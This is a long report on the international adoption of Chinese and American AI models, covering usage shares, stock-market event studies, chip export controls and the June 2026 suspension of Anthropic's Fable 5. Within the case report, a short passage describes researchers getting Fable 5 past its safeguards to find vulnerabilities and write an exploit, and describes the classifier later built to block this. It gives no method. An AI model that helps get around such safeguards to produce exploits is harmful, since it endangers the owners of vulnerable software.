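Some Chinese developers were earning little abroad in 2025, according to company accounts. MiniMax, one of the few to publish detailed figures, took in $53.4 million in the first nine months of the year, more than 70% of it from outside mainland China. Much of that revenue came from consumer products such as the companion app Talkie and a video generator, so it is a poor measure of demand for MiniMax's language models. ChatGPT's revenue in mid-2025 was about $12 billion a year, roughly 170 times MiniMax's annualized revenue. Chinese firms have since won far more token traffic, but prices have also fallen.

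### How the shares can differ by a factor of ten

| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Who makes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites | August 2025 | about 6% | people using a mostly free chatbot |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% | developers who run or adapt models themselves |
| Spending on OpenRouter | late September 2026 | roughly 17% (open models only) | developers, counted by what they pay |
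| Tokens on OpenRouter | 23 to 29 November 2026 | at least 66% | developers, counted by how much text they process |

Part of the difference is timing, because the website data end before the release of the models that drove most of the later growth on OpenRouter. In August 2025, Chinese services had about 6% of website visits and Chinese models had roughly 16% of OpenRouter's tokens, a gap of less than threefold. The Chinese share of visits may have risen since.

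Most of the remaining difference comes from counting tokens rather than visits. An office worker who visits a chatbot 40 times a month and uses 2,000 tokens each time uses 80,000 tokens a month. A coding agent, a program that works through a task by itself, might read a 100,000-token project at each of 500 steps in one day, for a total of 50 million tokens. That one day of work adds as many tokens as 625 such office workers use in a month, but no visits. Walker writes that agents overtook people as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026.

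Agents also make price more important. The leading DeepSeek model costs about $0.65 per million output tokens on OpenRouter, compared with a list price of $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. That difference hardly matters to someone asking a few questions a day, but a company running agents around the clock may make or lose money on its product because of it.

All these measures miss copies running on private servers. There may be few such copies, since the hardware is expensive, or they may serve many of the users a foreign government would most like to know about.

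### National models built on foreign weights

Some models with a national label are built on another country's weights. Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 with support from a Japanese government programme. The model's configuration file lists DeepSeek V3 as its architecture. AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, develops Sea-Lion for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, and in November 2025 it released one built on Alibaba's Qwen.

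When someone in Tokyo uses Rakuten's model, which is built on a Chinese one, that use doesn't count toward the Chinese share of website visits or DeepSeek's market share in Microsoft's figures. Counts of derived models can include this link, but only if the developer declares which model it started from.

If their suppliers stopped cooperating, Rakuten and AI Singapore would lose nothing until the next version, because neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba can recall published weights. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, so AI Singapore cannot build a future Sea-Lion on that model in the same way. It could go back to an American open model, as it has already changed base once. Both organizations therefore depend on their suppliers, but only modestly, unless the best open models all come from one country.

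A model's developer and its host can also be in different countries. According to Walker, companies headquartered in the United States serve 44% of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers send to Chinese-built models. DonanımHaber counts more than 40 providers for the leading DeepSeek model alone. Customers can choose a Chinese model for its price and an American host for privacy, and many apparently do.

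### Why people choose a foreign model

Chinese chatbots had almost no users outside China and Hong Kong in 2024, even though they were free and American companies already refused customers in several countries. After DeepSeek released R1, their share rose in all 135 countries studied. Wang and Siler-Evans conclude that capability was the main barrier. Once a Chinese model was good enough, people tried it, and switching between chatbots was easy.

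They reached this conclusion largely by elimination, without measuring how good users thought each model was. R1 also got enormous publicity, and within days of its debut DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store. Curiosity could explain much of the jump to 13% and the later drop in visits. The website data can't distinguish that curiosity from a lasting judgement about quality. A capability threshold still looks necessary, since publicity for a poor model would probably have brought fewer lasting visits.

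Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that price drove ordinary users' choices. Chinese models cost developers between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones in July 2025, but all the main services had a free version, and about 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. Microsoft disagrees, arguing that DeepSeek's free service removed the need for credit cards and paid upgrades. One of RAND's own results gives Microsoft's view some support. After R1's release, Chinese models tended to have larger shares in poorer countries, but the correlation between their share and income per person was weak (−0.25) and would account for only about 6% of the variation between countries.

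The evidence on price is much stronger for developers. 许 reports that Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026 and expected to save millions of dollars within months. OpenRouter's staff put the saving from Chinese open models at 60% to 90%. Global Times quotes a UBS estimate that Chinese API prices are 10% to 20% of foreign ones.

Wang and Siler-Evans compared how many languages each model claimed to support and found that Chinese developers had nearly caught up. DeepSeek claimed 102 languages and Qwen3 claimed 119, compared with 111 for Gemini and 15 for Claude. Wang and Siler-Evans acknowledge that these counts don't measure fluency. Microsoft reports that GPT-3.5 scored 16 on a Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. AI use among working-age South Koreans rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in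 the second, which Microsoft attributes partly to the models' better Korean and partly to government policy and a craze for AI-generated pictures. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) also attributes part of Japan's growth in AI use to better Japanese.

RAND and Microsoft studied different questions. Language quality seems to affect whether people use AI at all, and in South Korea an American company benefited. Nobody has compared market shares with measured fluency, so it is untested whether language quality also determines whether people choose an American or a Chinese model.

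AP reports that DeepSeek's share tended to be higher where it was the default chatbot on widely sold phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Microsoft adds that Huawei and others promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and telecoms services. Defaults influence what people use, but Chinese phones also sell well in countries where incomes are low and American services are scarce, which could also explain DeepSeek's higher share. A proper test would compare DeepSeek use among owners of Chinese phones and owners of other phones in the same country.

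DeepSeek's biggest shares are in places where American services face restrictions, including Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran. In China, the government's internet controls also keep out foreign chatbots. Chinese services had a negligible share in Russia in 2024, when the same American restrictions applied, but DeepSeek had 43% of the market there by late 2025. The timing suggests that refusing to supply a country helps a rival only when the rival has a good enough product. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran are also politically closer to China than most countries, so the effects of restrictions and alignment are hard to separate. Wang and Siler-Evans found the smallest increases mainly in Europe, Australia, and East and South Asia, where most of the countries are American allies or partners.

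Chinese embassies issued 401 announcements of AI cooperation between 2015 and May 2025, and American embassies issued 304. The Chinese announcements named countries 1,257 times in total, and the American ones 473 times. Chinese embassies had made such announcements with 113 different countries by 2024, when hardly anyone outside China used a Chinese chatbot, so embassy work doesn't explain which chatbots ordinary people choose. It might still help win government contracts, which data on website visits would not show. The count also treats a student workshop and a national agreement as equal.

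### What a share of use says about influence

DeepSeek's surge suggests that market share is an unreliable measure of influence. The Chinese share of visits rose fourfold in two months and then halved within six months, even though Chinese services kept more than half of the visits they had gained. If the United States cut off a country's access to ChatGPT, most users of the free version could switch to a Chinese chatbot the same day. American services' 93% share of visits therefore gives Washington little leverage where the users are consumers. Wang and Siler-Evans call the American lead fragile for the same reason.

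Total use is also a poor guide to which users' loss of access would do the most harm. A cyber defence agency may send a tiny fraction of its country's tokens. A start-up that sorts customer emails may send thousands of times more, yet be able to change supplier over a weekend. None of these measures breaks a country's use down by task.

Usage shares are better evidence of a model's reach than of its influence. Juan Lavista Ferres, the chief data scientist of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, told AP that DeepSeek answers political questions very differently from American models, which "can have an influence on the world". If 43% of AI users in Russia rely on DeepSeek, many people there see those answers, but it would take experiments to show whether the answers change their minds. Beijing may also gain less from reach in such places than the figure suggests, because many of these users already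 lived under governments friendly to China. Microsoft may well be right that open-source AI can work as "a geopolitical instrument", but its evidence only covers adoption.

Spending is the best guide to whether exports strengthen the supplier's industry, and American firms have a much larger share of spending than of tokens. The power to cut users off depends on which company hosts the model. If a developer in Nairobi runs DeepSeek through an American cloud company, that usage adds to the Chinese total in OpenRouter's rankings, but the US government, not China's, could have the account closed.

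## Event studies: what rival releases and export controls moved

An event study compares prices or behaviour just before and just after a dated event to estimate the event's effect. It can help test whether a particular release or government order changed which models people use, which usage shares can't show. Researchers have used this method to study two Chinese model releases, American chip controls and the temporary withdrawal of an American model.

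### How the method works

Suppose a company's shares fall 5% on the day a rival launches a product. If they would have fallen 1% anyway because the whole market fell, the launch accounts for only four percentage points of the drop.

effect = observed change − change expected without the event

Researchers have to estimate the expected change because they can't observe it. For share prices, they usually base the estimate on how the share has moved with the market in the past. For behaviour, they often use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group that the event did not affect.

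The result measures the event's effect only if four conditions hold. The event must surprise investors, because prices already reflect what they expect. No other shock may hit only the affected group at the same time. The comparison group must have followed the same trend beforehand, and it must not react to the event itself. Researchers can check some of this with a placebo test, which repeats the comparison for a period without such an event and should give a result close to zero.

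Even the date of an event is a matter of judgement. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social media posts, dates the event to 27 January because public attention peaked then. A long event window includes the effects of unrelated news, while a short window chosen because prices moved in it is bound to contain a large move, which makes the release look more important than a typical one.

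### Two Chinese releases and the stock market

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared share prices around the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The American market as a whole fell by the same amount each time, but different companies lost the most.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
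| SOX (chip companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |

Taboga's explanation starts with the two models' prices. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for its reasoning model o1-preview, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek also put the computing cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, against an outside estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Later analyses cast doubt on DeepSeek's figures, but investors reacted to them at the time. If good models needed so little computing power, the world might need fewer of Nvidia's chips.

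Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, roughly half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used more tokens than most models to reach an answer. Running the testing firm Artificial Analysis's full set of evaluations cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Taboga concludes that investors learned of one more credible supplier at an existing price. Zhipu had the most to lose because GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index until Kimi K3's release.

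These figures are raw price changes, not adjusted for the market, and Taboga does not treat them as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also marking down chip shares while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Because other news can raise prices as well as lower them, Taboga warns that the releases may have lowered prices by more than the observed falls. The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* likewise describes a wider sell-off in Asian technology shares, amid worries that a long AI rally had gone too far.

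The two episodes are also less comparable than the table suggests. Zhipu and MiniMax had no listed shares in January 2025, so nobody knows whether R1 would have lowered their share prices as much as Kimi K3 did. The windows also differ in length. Taboga measures from the close on the first day to the close on the last, and 24 January 2025 was a Friday, so the R1 figures cover one trading day and the Kimi K3 figures cover two.

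That second day may matter for Zhipu. The Straits Times dates the release to 17 July and reports that Zhipu's shares fell 28%, their largest fall since listing. If that is the closing figure for 17 July, the shares had already lost about 10% the day before. Taboga dates the release to 16 July, so the earlier fall might be an early reaction, a leak or unrelated selling. The newspaper reports a 16% fall for MiniMax, which leaves only about 1% for the day before.

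Even so, it is hard to explain Zhipu's loss of more than a quarter of its value in one day as part of a general sell-off, since the Nasdaq 100 lost 1.5% on 17 July. The release of Kimi K3 probably caused most of Zhipu's fall. The release's effect on American companies is much harder to separate from that of other news. Nvidia fell less than the chip index that July, whereas in January 2025 it fell almost twice as far as the index.

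### What happened after the prices moved

Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. After R1, they feared weaker demand for chips, but Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Taboga attributes this to people using far more tokens as they became cheaper, and to agents needing more tokens for each task. The fear behind the 17% fall did not come true in the following year, though the revenue figures don't prove that R1 raised demand.

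American developers kept growing as well. Taboga estimates that weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Their share of the platform's tokens fell from 64% to 23% over the same period, almost entirely in 2026. Chinese and other open models grew faster, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the American developers' sales would have grown more without them.

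Rivals also responded quickly. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days of R1's rise and released its o3-mini reasoning model on 31 January. About a week after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it and moved to the top of Artificial Analysis's index. A laboratory can't train a flagship model in a week, so Kimi K3 could have affected the timing of the release but hardly the new model's capabilities. Some commentators think American laboratories hold finished models in reserve for such moments, though no public evidence confirms it.

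If they do, a strong foreign release could speed up the race even if no laboratory did better research, because each side would release models sooner and might test them for less time. Two episodes are too few to establish this pattern.

Moonshot could not meet demand for its new model and stopped taking new subscriptions within days. A release can therefore lower a rival's share price before many of the rival's customers switch.

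### Which competitors lose when a model spreads

Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi all publish strong open-weight models, yet none lost more than 1.3% around the release of Kimi K3, and Xiaomi gained 3.9%. These companies also sell cloud services, phones, games or advertising, while Zhipu and MiniMax depend much more on selling models. Taboga infers that a new model hurts companies that sell something similar and have little else to sell, regardless of their country.

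The evidence on American laboratories is weaker because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly listed. Taboga used futures on their shares that traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading is light and prices are unreliable. OpenAI futures fell 5.0% and Anthropic futures fell 1.8%.

Investors judged that a Chinese release would do the most harm to other Chinese developers, which complicates the idea that a model's spread strengthens its home country at a rival country's expense. Beijing may gain foreign users through Moonshot but lose a second supplier if Zhipu can no longer raise money. By the same logic, a cheap, widely available American flagship model would probably have little effect on Alibaba but could hurt specialist laboratories in any country.

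Customer data support the same conclusion. Lisk's student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), used weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate how users respond when a model's price changes. When one open product's price rises by 10%, use of another open product rises by about 1.3%, and use of a closed product by less than 0.1%. Closed products show the same pattern. Averaged over the ten largest products, switching within the open or closed group was about 15 times as strong as switching between the two groups.

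If that holds, an American hosted model that spreads abroad takes most of its customers from other American hosted models. When one becomes unavailable, most of its users should likewise move to another American model, and far fewer to a Chinese open model. If a government withheld all American hosted models, users would be left with only the weaker substitute, and Lisk's estimates provide little evidence of how they would respond.

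Lisk's ratio has limits. Prices of individual models hardly changed, so Lisk combined each company's models into broad classes and estimated demand for those. The statistical model also sorts products only into open and closed, so it can't show whether users prefer a particular country's models. The data end just before the closed American models' share of OpenRouter fell from around three fifths to less than a quarter, so the barrier between the two groups may be lower now.

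### American chip controls and activity on GitHub

Some commentators trace R1's low cost partly to engineers working around American chip limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) uses activity on GitHub, the code-hosting site, to examine whether such limits also pushed Chinese developers towards open models. GitHub records when programmers "fork" a project, which means making their own copy to work on.

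The study counts forks in the five weeks around four American policy events:

- the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised chipmaking in the United States
- the export controls on advanced chips of October 2022
- the expansion of those controls in October 2023
- a further revision in December 2024

After these events, projects related to language models gained an average of 143 extra China-associated forks per thousand projects each week, compared with 12 extra US-associated ones. The gap was widest around the events that restricted access to advanced chips.

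Jin and colleagues then compare this gap with the same gap for projects that have nothing to do with language models. This is a triple-difference design:

(China − US change for language-model projects) − (China − US change for other projects)

If Chinese programmers became busier on GitHub that month, both bracketed differences would rise, and subtracting one from the other would cancel the increase. If other projects had gained 0.05 more China-associated than US-associated forks, for example, the triple difference would be 0.131 − 0.05 = 0.081. The 0.05 is invented because Jin and colleagues plot this estimate week by week and give no single figure.

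The weakest part of the design is that it assigns forks to countries by the hour they were made, rather than by where the project or programmer comes from. Jin and colleagues label every fork made from hour 0 through hour 17 of the day "China-associated" and assign all later ones to the United States. If these hours are in Coordinated Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the China group includes Europe's whole working day and the morning on the American east coast. The China group also covers 18 hours of the day and the American group six, so a worldwide increase spread evenly over the day would look three times as large for China. The reported increase for China is about 12 times as large as for the United States, so the proxy alone probably doesn't explain the result, but it makes the size of the difference unreliable.

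Timing causes further problems. The baseline for each event is the week before it, and the week before the controls of 7 October 2022 was China's National Day holiday. Chinese programmers returning to work would have produced a rise with or without the controls. The triple difference removes this effect only if the holiday affected both kinds of project equally. DeepSeek published its V3 model in late December 2024, within five weeks of that month's revision of the controls, which gave programmers another reason to copy language-model projects.

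### Did the controls make China's AI more open?

Jin and colleagues also looked at research papers. From late 2022 to 2025, Chinese institutions pulled ahead of American ones in papers on running models with less computing power, for example by compressing them. This fits the idea that scarce chips directed research towards efficiency. However, the study measures the gap in the number of papers, and China's total output of AI papers was rising fast, so the gap could have widened even if neither country had changed its priorities. Comparing each topic's share of each country's AI papers would be more convincing.

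Evidence of how widely Chinese models are used abroad also varies by source. Chinese and American researchers mention Qwen and DeepSeek in papers at similar rates. Researchers at companies use both countries' models, with a modest preference for their own country's. American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT or Claude but almost never a Chinese model. Jin and colleagues suspect that American companies use Chinese models more than their patents show and leave out the names from legal caution. Publication delay may be another reason, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and Chinese models became widely popular only in 2025.

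China was already promoting open technology before the chip controls. A 2015 government strategy called for open and collaborative innovation, and the five-year plan adopted in 2021 supported open-source communities. Companies also had a commercial reason to release models openly, since a newcomer without a large sales force can win attention by giving its model away. American laboratories such as Meta published weights while facing no chip controls. ChatGPT's release in late 2022, within two months of the most important controls, set off a worldwide rush to build language models.

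Jin and colleagues write that the controls are "associated with" a more open Chinese ecosystem. The fork counts offer some evidence of a reaction lasting weeks, but they can't show why Alibaba or Moonshot chose over several years to publish weights. The controls may well have strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway, because a model that runs on a company's own machines is worth more when foreign supplies look uncertain. The size of that effect is unknown. All four events also concern chips or chipmaking, so the study is only indirect evidence about what happens when a government withholds a model.

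### Did users move between suppliers?

No published study appears to have measured how many users moved to a rival country's models after an export control or a major release, though several come close. The jump in visits to DeepSeek in early 2025 shows new traffic but not where it came from.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use on OpenRouter around three American model releases. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its previous Sonnet model dropped, while use of DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly with no visible loss for other models, so it seems mostly to have attracted new use. Fradkin notes that such comparisons assume that nothing else of similar size happened at the same time and that the release did not draw people onto OpenRouter or away from it. News of a major release could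 easily violate the second assumption.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found the same pattern with data to December 2025. Their records from companies using Microsoft's cloud also show that, in any month, more than half of these companies used a single model, and most of the others sent over 90% of their requests to one. Most of the models on offer there came from OpenAI, so the figures are a poor measure of loyalty to a country. But they suggest that many companies don't regularly use a second model, which would make a sudden cut-off more disruptive.

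*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) is the closest study of a withdrawal, the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5. It tracked 297 programmers who had used the model for proposed code changes on GitHub. Before the suspension, 82.3% of the changes they made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named the older Claude Opus 4.8. After access returned, only 26.9% named Fable 5.

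That last figure overstates how many people gave up on the model. Anthropic limited subscribers' use of Fable 5 for the first week, and one programmer's custom label hid the model's name on more than a quarter of the later changes. The study also covers only Anthropic's own tool. These programmers credited any Claude model in 16.5% of their code changes in the three days before the suspension and in 6.7% during it, the same level as before Fable 5 came out. Some of them may have moved work to OpenAI or a Chinese model, and some may have stopped crediting Claude.

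Hua mainly tested whether losing the better model made programmers less productive. Compared with 8,908 programmers who used Opus 4.8 throughout, those with access to Fable 5 had 1.4 percentage points more of their changes accepted within a week, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. A placebo test comparing two periods without Fable 5, the weeks before its release and the suspension, gave −2.6 points, with a range that also includes zero. For this kind of work, the best substitute was nearly as good, but it came from the same supplier. Programmers approved almost all of their own changes, so the measure would miss any loss of quality they didn't notice.

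### A study that would measure the movement

The quantity to measure is the diversion ratio, the share of lost use that moves to a particular rival. Imagine a group of foreign companies that each month send 1,000 units of work to an American model and 200 to Chinese models. After a cut-off, the American figure drops to zero and the Chinese figure rises to 500. Over the same month, similar companies that kept their access raise their Chinese use from 200 to 260 and leave their American use unchanged. The diversion to Chinese models is

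(300 − 60) / 1,000 = 24%

Without the comparison group, the estimate would be 30%, because use of Chinese models was growing anyway. The rest of the lost work might go to other American models, go to the companies' own staff or not be done at all, and each outcome would affect American influence differently.

Researchers could use Anthropic's 2025 ban on companies with majority owners in China and other excluded regions to test whether losing access pushes companies toward Chinese models. They could compare companies just above the 50% ownership line with companies just below it, which should otherwise be similar. But there may be too few companies near the line for a precise estimate, and many of the barred companies already had ties to China that made a Chinese model an easy choice.

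The study would need records that track the same customers across several suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI each have records of only their own sales. OpenRouter has records across suppliers, but its customers are unusually ready to switch, so its data would exaggerate how much buyers move between suppliers. Company payment records would cover more typical buyers, though not those who download a model and run it themselves. The researchers should analyze each type of task separately, since some are much easier than others to move to a new supplier.

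Comparing affected and unaffected customers could still understate the effect of a cut-off. A company that keeps its access may see others lose theirs and start moving to a rival as a precaution, and its move would then count as part of the normal trend. The June 2026 suspension is harder to study because it applied to every customer in the world, which left no unaffected country for comparison.

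## Case report: the 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the order as the first US use of export controls on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one. The evidence about the suspension's effects consists of letters, company statements and traffic counts.

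On 9 June, three days before the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

### From the first letter to the return of access

Anthropic received the order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It required the company to get an individual licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to a foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. Its older models, including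 Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

Talks began immediately. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that the list consisted of about 100 pre-approved American organisations. Fable 5 remained suspended. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that, the same day, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners.

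Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* dates the order from 12 to 30 June, which gives the usual figure of 18 days. Hua counts 19 days, to 1 July.

Foreign cybersecurity partners waited longer than American ones to regain Mythos 5. When the order ended, Anthropic had restored the model only to American organisations and was still arranging wider access with the government. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but did not quantify the harm. These partners probably had the most to lose, because no downloadable model came close to Mythos 5 on the hardest cyber tasks.

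### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carried Reuters' account of the letter. Bloomberg, which also saw a copy, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts could be true if Lutnick cited a legal ground without giving evidence for it.

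The alarm began with Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury secretary about the finding on 11 June, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. Amazon has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, supplies its computing power and sells competing models, so outsiders can't easily judge its motives. Reviewers at the National Security Agency also raised concerns, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Another report suggested that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press notes that this claim rests on a single source.

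Anthropic answered that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit. If that is right, anyone in the world could already have done the same with Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

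Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result. The government published nothing that would let outsiders check them. More than 80 independent cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved it.

In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought contract terms that would keep the models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further political punishment. If the dispute involved only Anthropic, foreign buyers could protect themselves by choosing another American supplier. But OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 at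 the government's request, which suggests that the risk was wider.

The US government won concessions from Anthropic, an American company, rather than from any importing country. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful models, faster warnings about misuse and a share of its computing power for government testing.

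### Treating use of a hosted model as an export

Export law usually covers things that leave the country or pass into foreign hands, such as chips, source code and technical data. With a hosted model, only questions and answers travel. The Commerce Department's export control bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes this history and adds that a bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which implies that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked it.

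Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence privately, through an "is-informed" letter, when a product might reach a hostile military intelligence service. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner. The department fairly regularly sends such letters to chip companies, but about particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

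Mayer Brown also noted that the statute defines controlled technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick did not name the item for which Fable 5 was necessary. The firm still thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the concern about foreign intelligence services a factual basis.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick then withdrew the order, which resolved most of the company's complaint, so courts may not decide soon whether it was legal. Until they do, foreign buyers have to assume that Washington can issue a similar order again.

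### What customers did while Fable 5 was off

The claim that the order sent buyers to China rests largely on *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on yage.ai. It adds up the input tokens each developer's models received on OpenRouter and concludes that the Chinese developer Zhipu "ate" Anthropic's share with its new GLM-5.2. The weekly figures for June support a weaker conclusion.

| Share of OpenRouter input tokens | 2–8 June (before Fable 5) | 9–15 June (release and order) | 16–22 June (Fable 5 off) | 23–29 June (Fable 5 off) |
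|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Zhipu (GLM-5.2 only) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 37.9% | 43.1% | 37.2% | 37.0% |
| All five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The combined share of the five Chinese developers barely changed. Zhipu gained while DeepSeek and Tencent lost, which fits Lisk's finding that customers switch mostly among open models. Anthropic's share fell by 1.5 points between the week before Fable 5's release and the last week of the suspension, but its traffic on OpenRouter rose from roughly 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion input tokens a week as the platform grew quickly. Google, which the order did not cover, lost more share than Anthropic did.

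Small changes in these shares mean little. The listed developers' shares add up to almost 100% in the first two weeks and 95% in the last, so the post's counts may be inconsistent. The post also omits the older GLM-5.1, which had just under 2% of traffic in early June. With that model included, Zhipu gained between five and six percentage points.

Zhipu's older model normally received about 63 billion input tokens a day, but it received 42, 36 and 50 billion on the three days after the shutdown. The first two of those days were a weekend, which explains part of the dip. The loss of Fable 5 by itself therefore brought Zhipu no visible increase in traffic. Zhipu's traffic jumped only on 16 and 17 June, when GLM-5.2 became available on the platform.

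The order may still have helped GLM-5.2 by removing a strong rival in its launch week. But a good Chinese release can evidently attract users without an American shutdown. A month later, when Fable 5 was back on sale, Kimi K3 drew more customers than Moonshot could serve.

The programmers Hua tracked, most of whom moved to Opus 4.8, did not slow down. They opened an average of 4.8 proposed code changes a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. They had not come to depend on Fable 5. They had been able to use it for only three days before the suspension, and in that time they credited it in only about 14% of their proposed changes. Hua's data do not show which countries they live in.

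Subscribers' slow return to Fable 5 in July is poor evidence of lost trust, because after the first week they had to pay for the model with usage credits.

Investors reacted more strongly than customers did. Zhipu's shares closed 33% higher on the Monday after the order, according to AI Central. Zhipu had also announced GLM-5.2 that weekend, so the rise can't be attributed to the order alone.

### Sales pitches and forecasts

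Rivals quickly promoted their own products. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable" and stressed that GLM-5.2 was fully open (Shen, 2026, *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*). In late June, two more companies presented products as alternatives (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, offered Fugu, which coordinates several existing models, and said it matched Fable 5 on benchmarks. 360 Security, a Beijing firm, said its vulnerability tool Tulongfeng rivalled Mythos.

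Neither company appears to have publicly reported winning any sales because of the order. Fugu would give only partial protection against another cut-off, because its customers would still rely on the companies that supply the models it coordinates. Tulongfeng comes from a Chinese security company, and many Western governments would hesitate to let such a company search their software for flaws.

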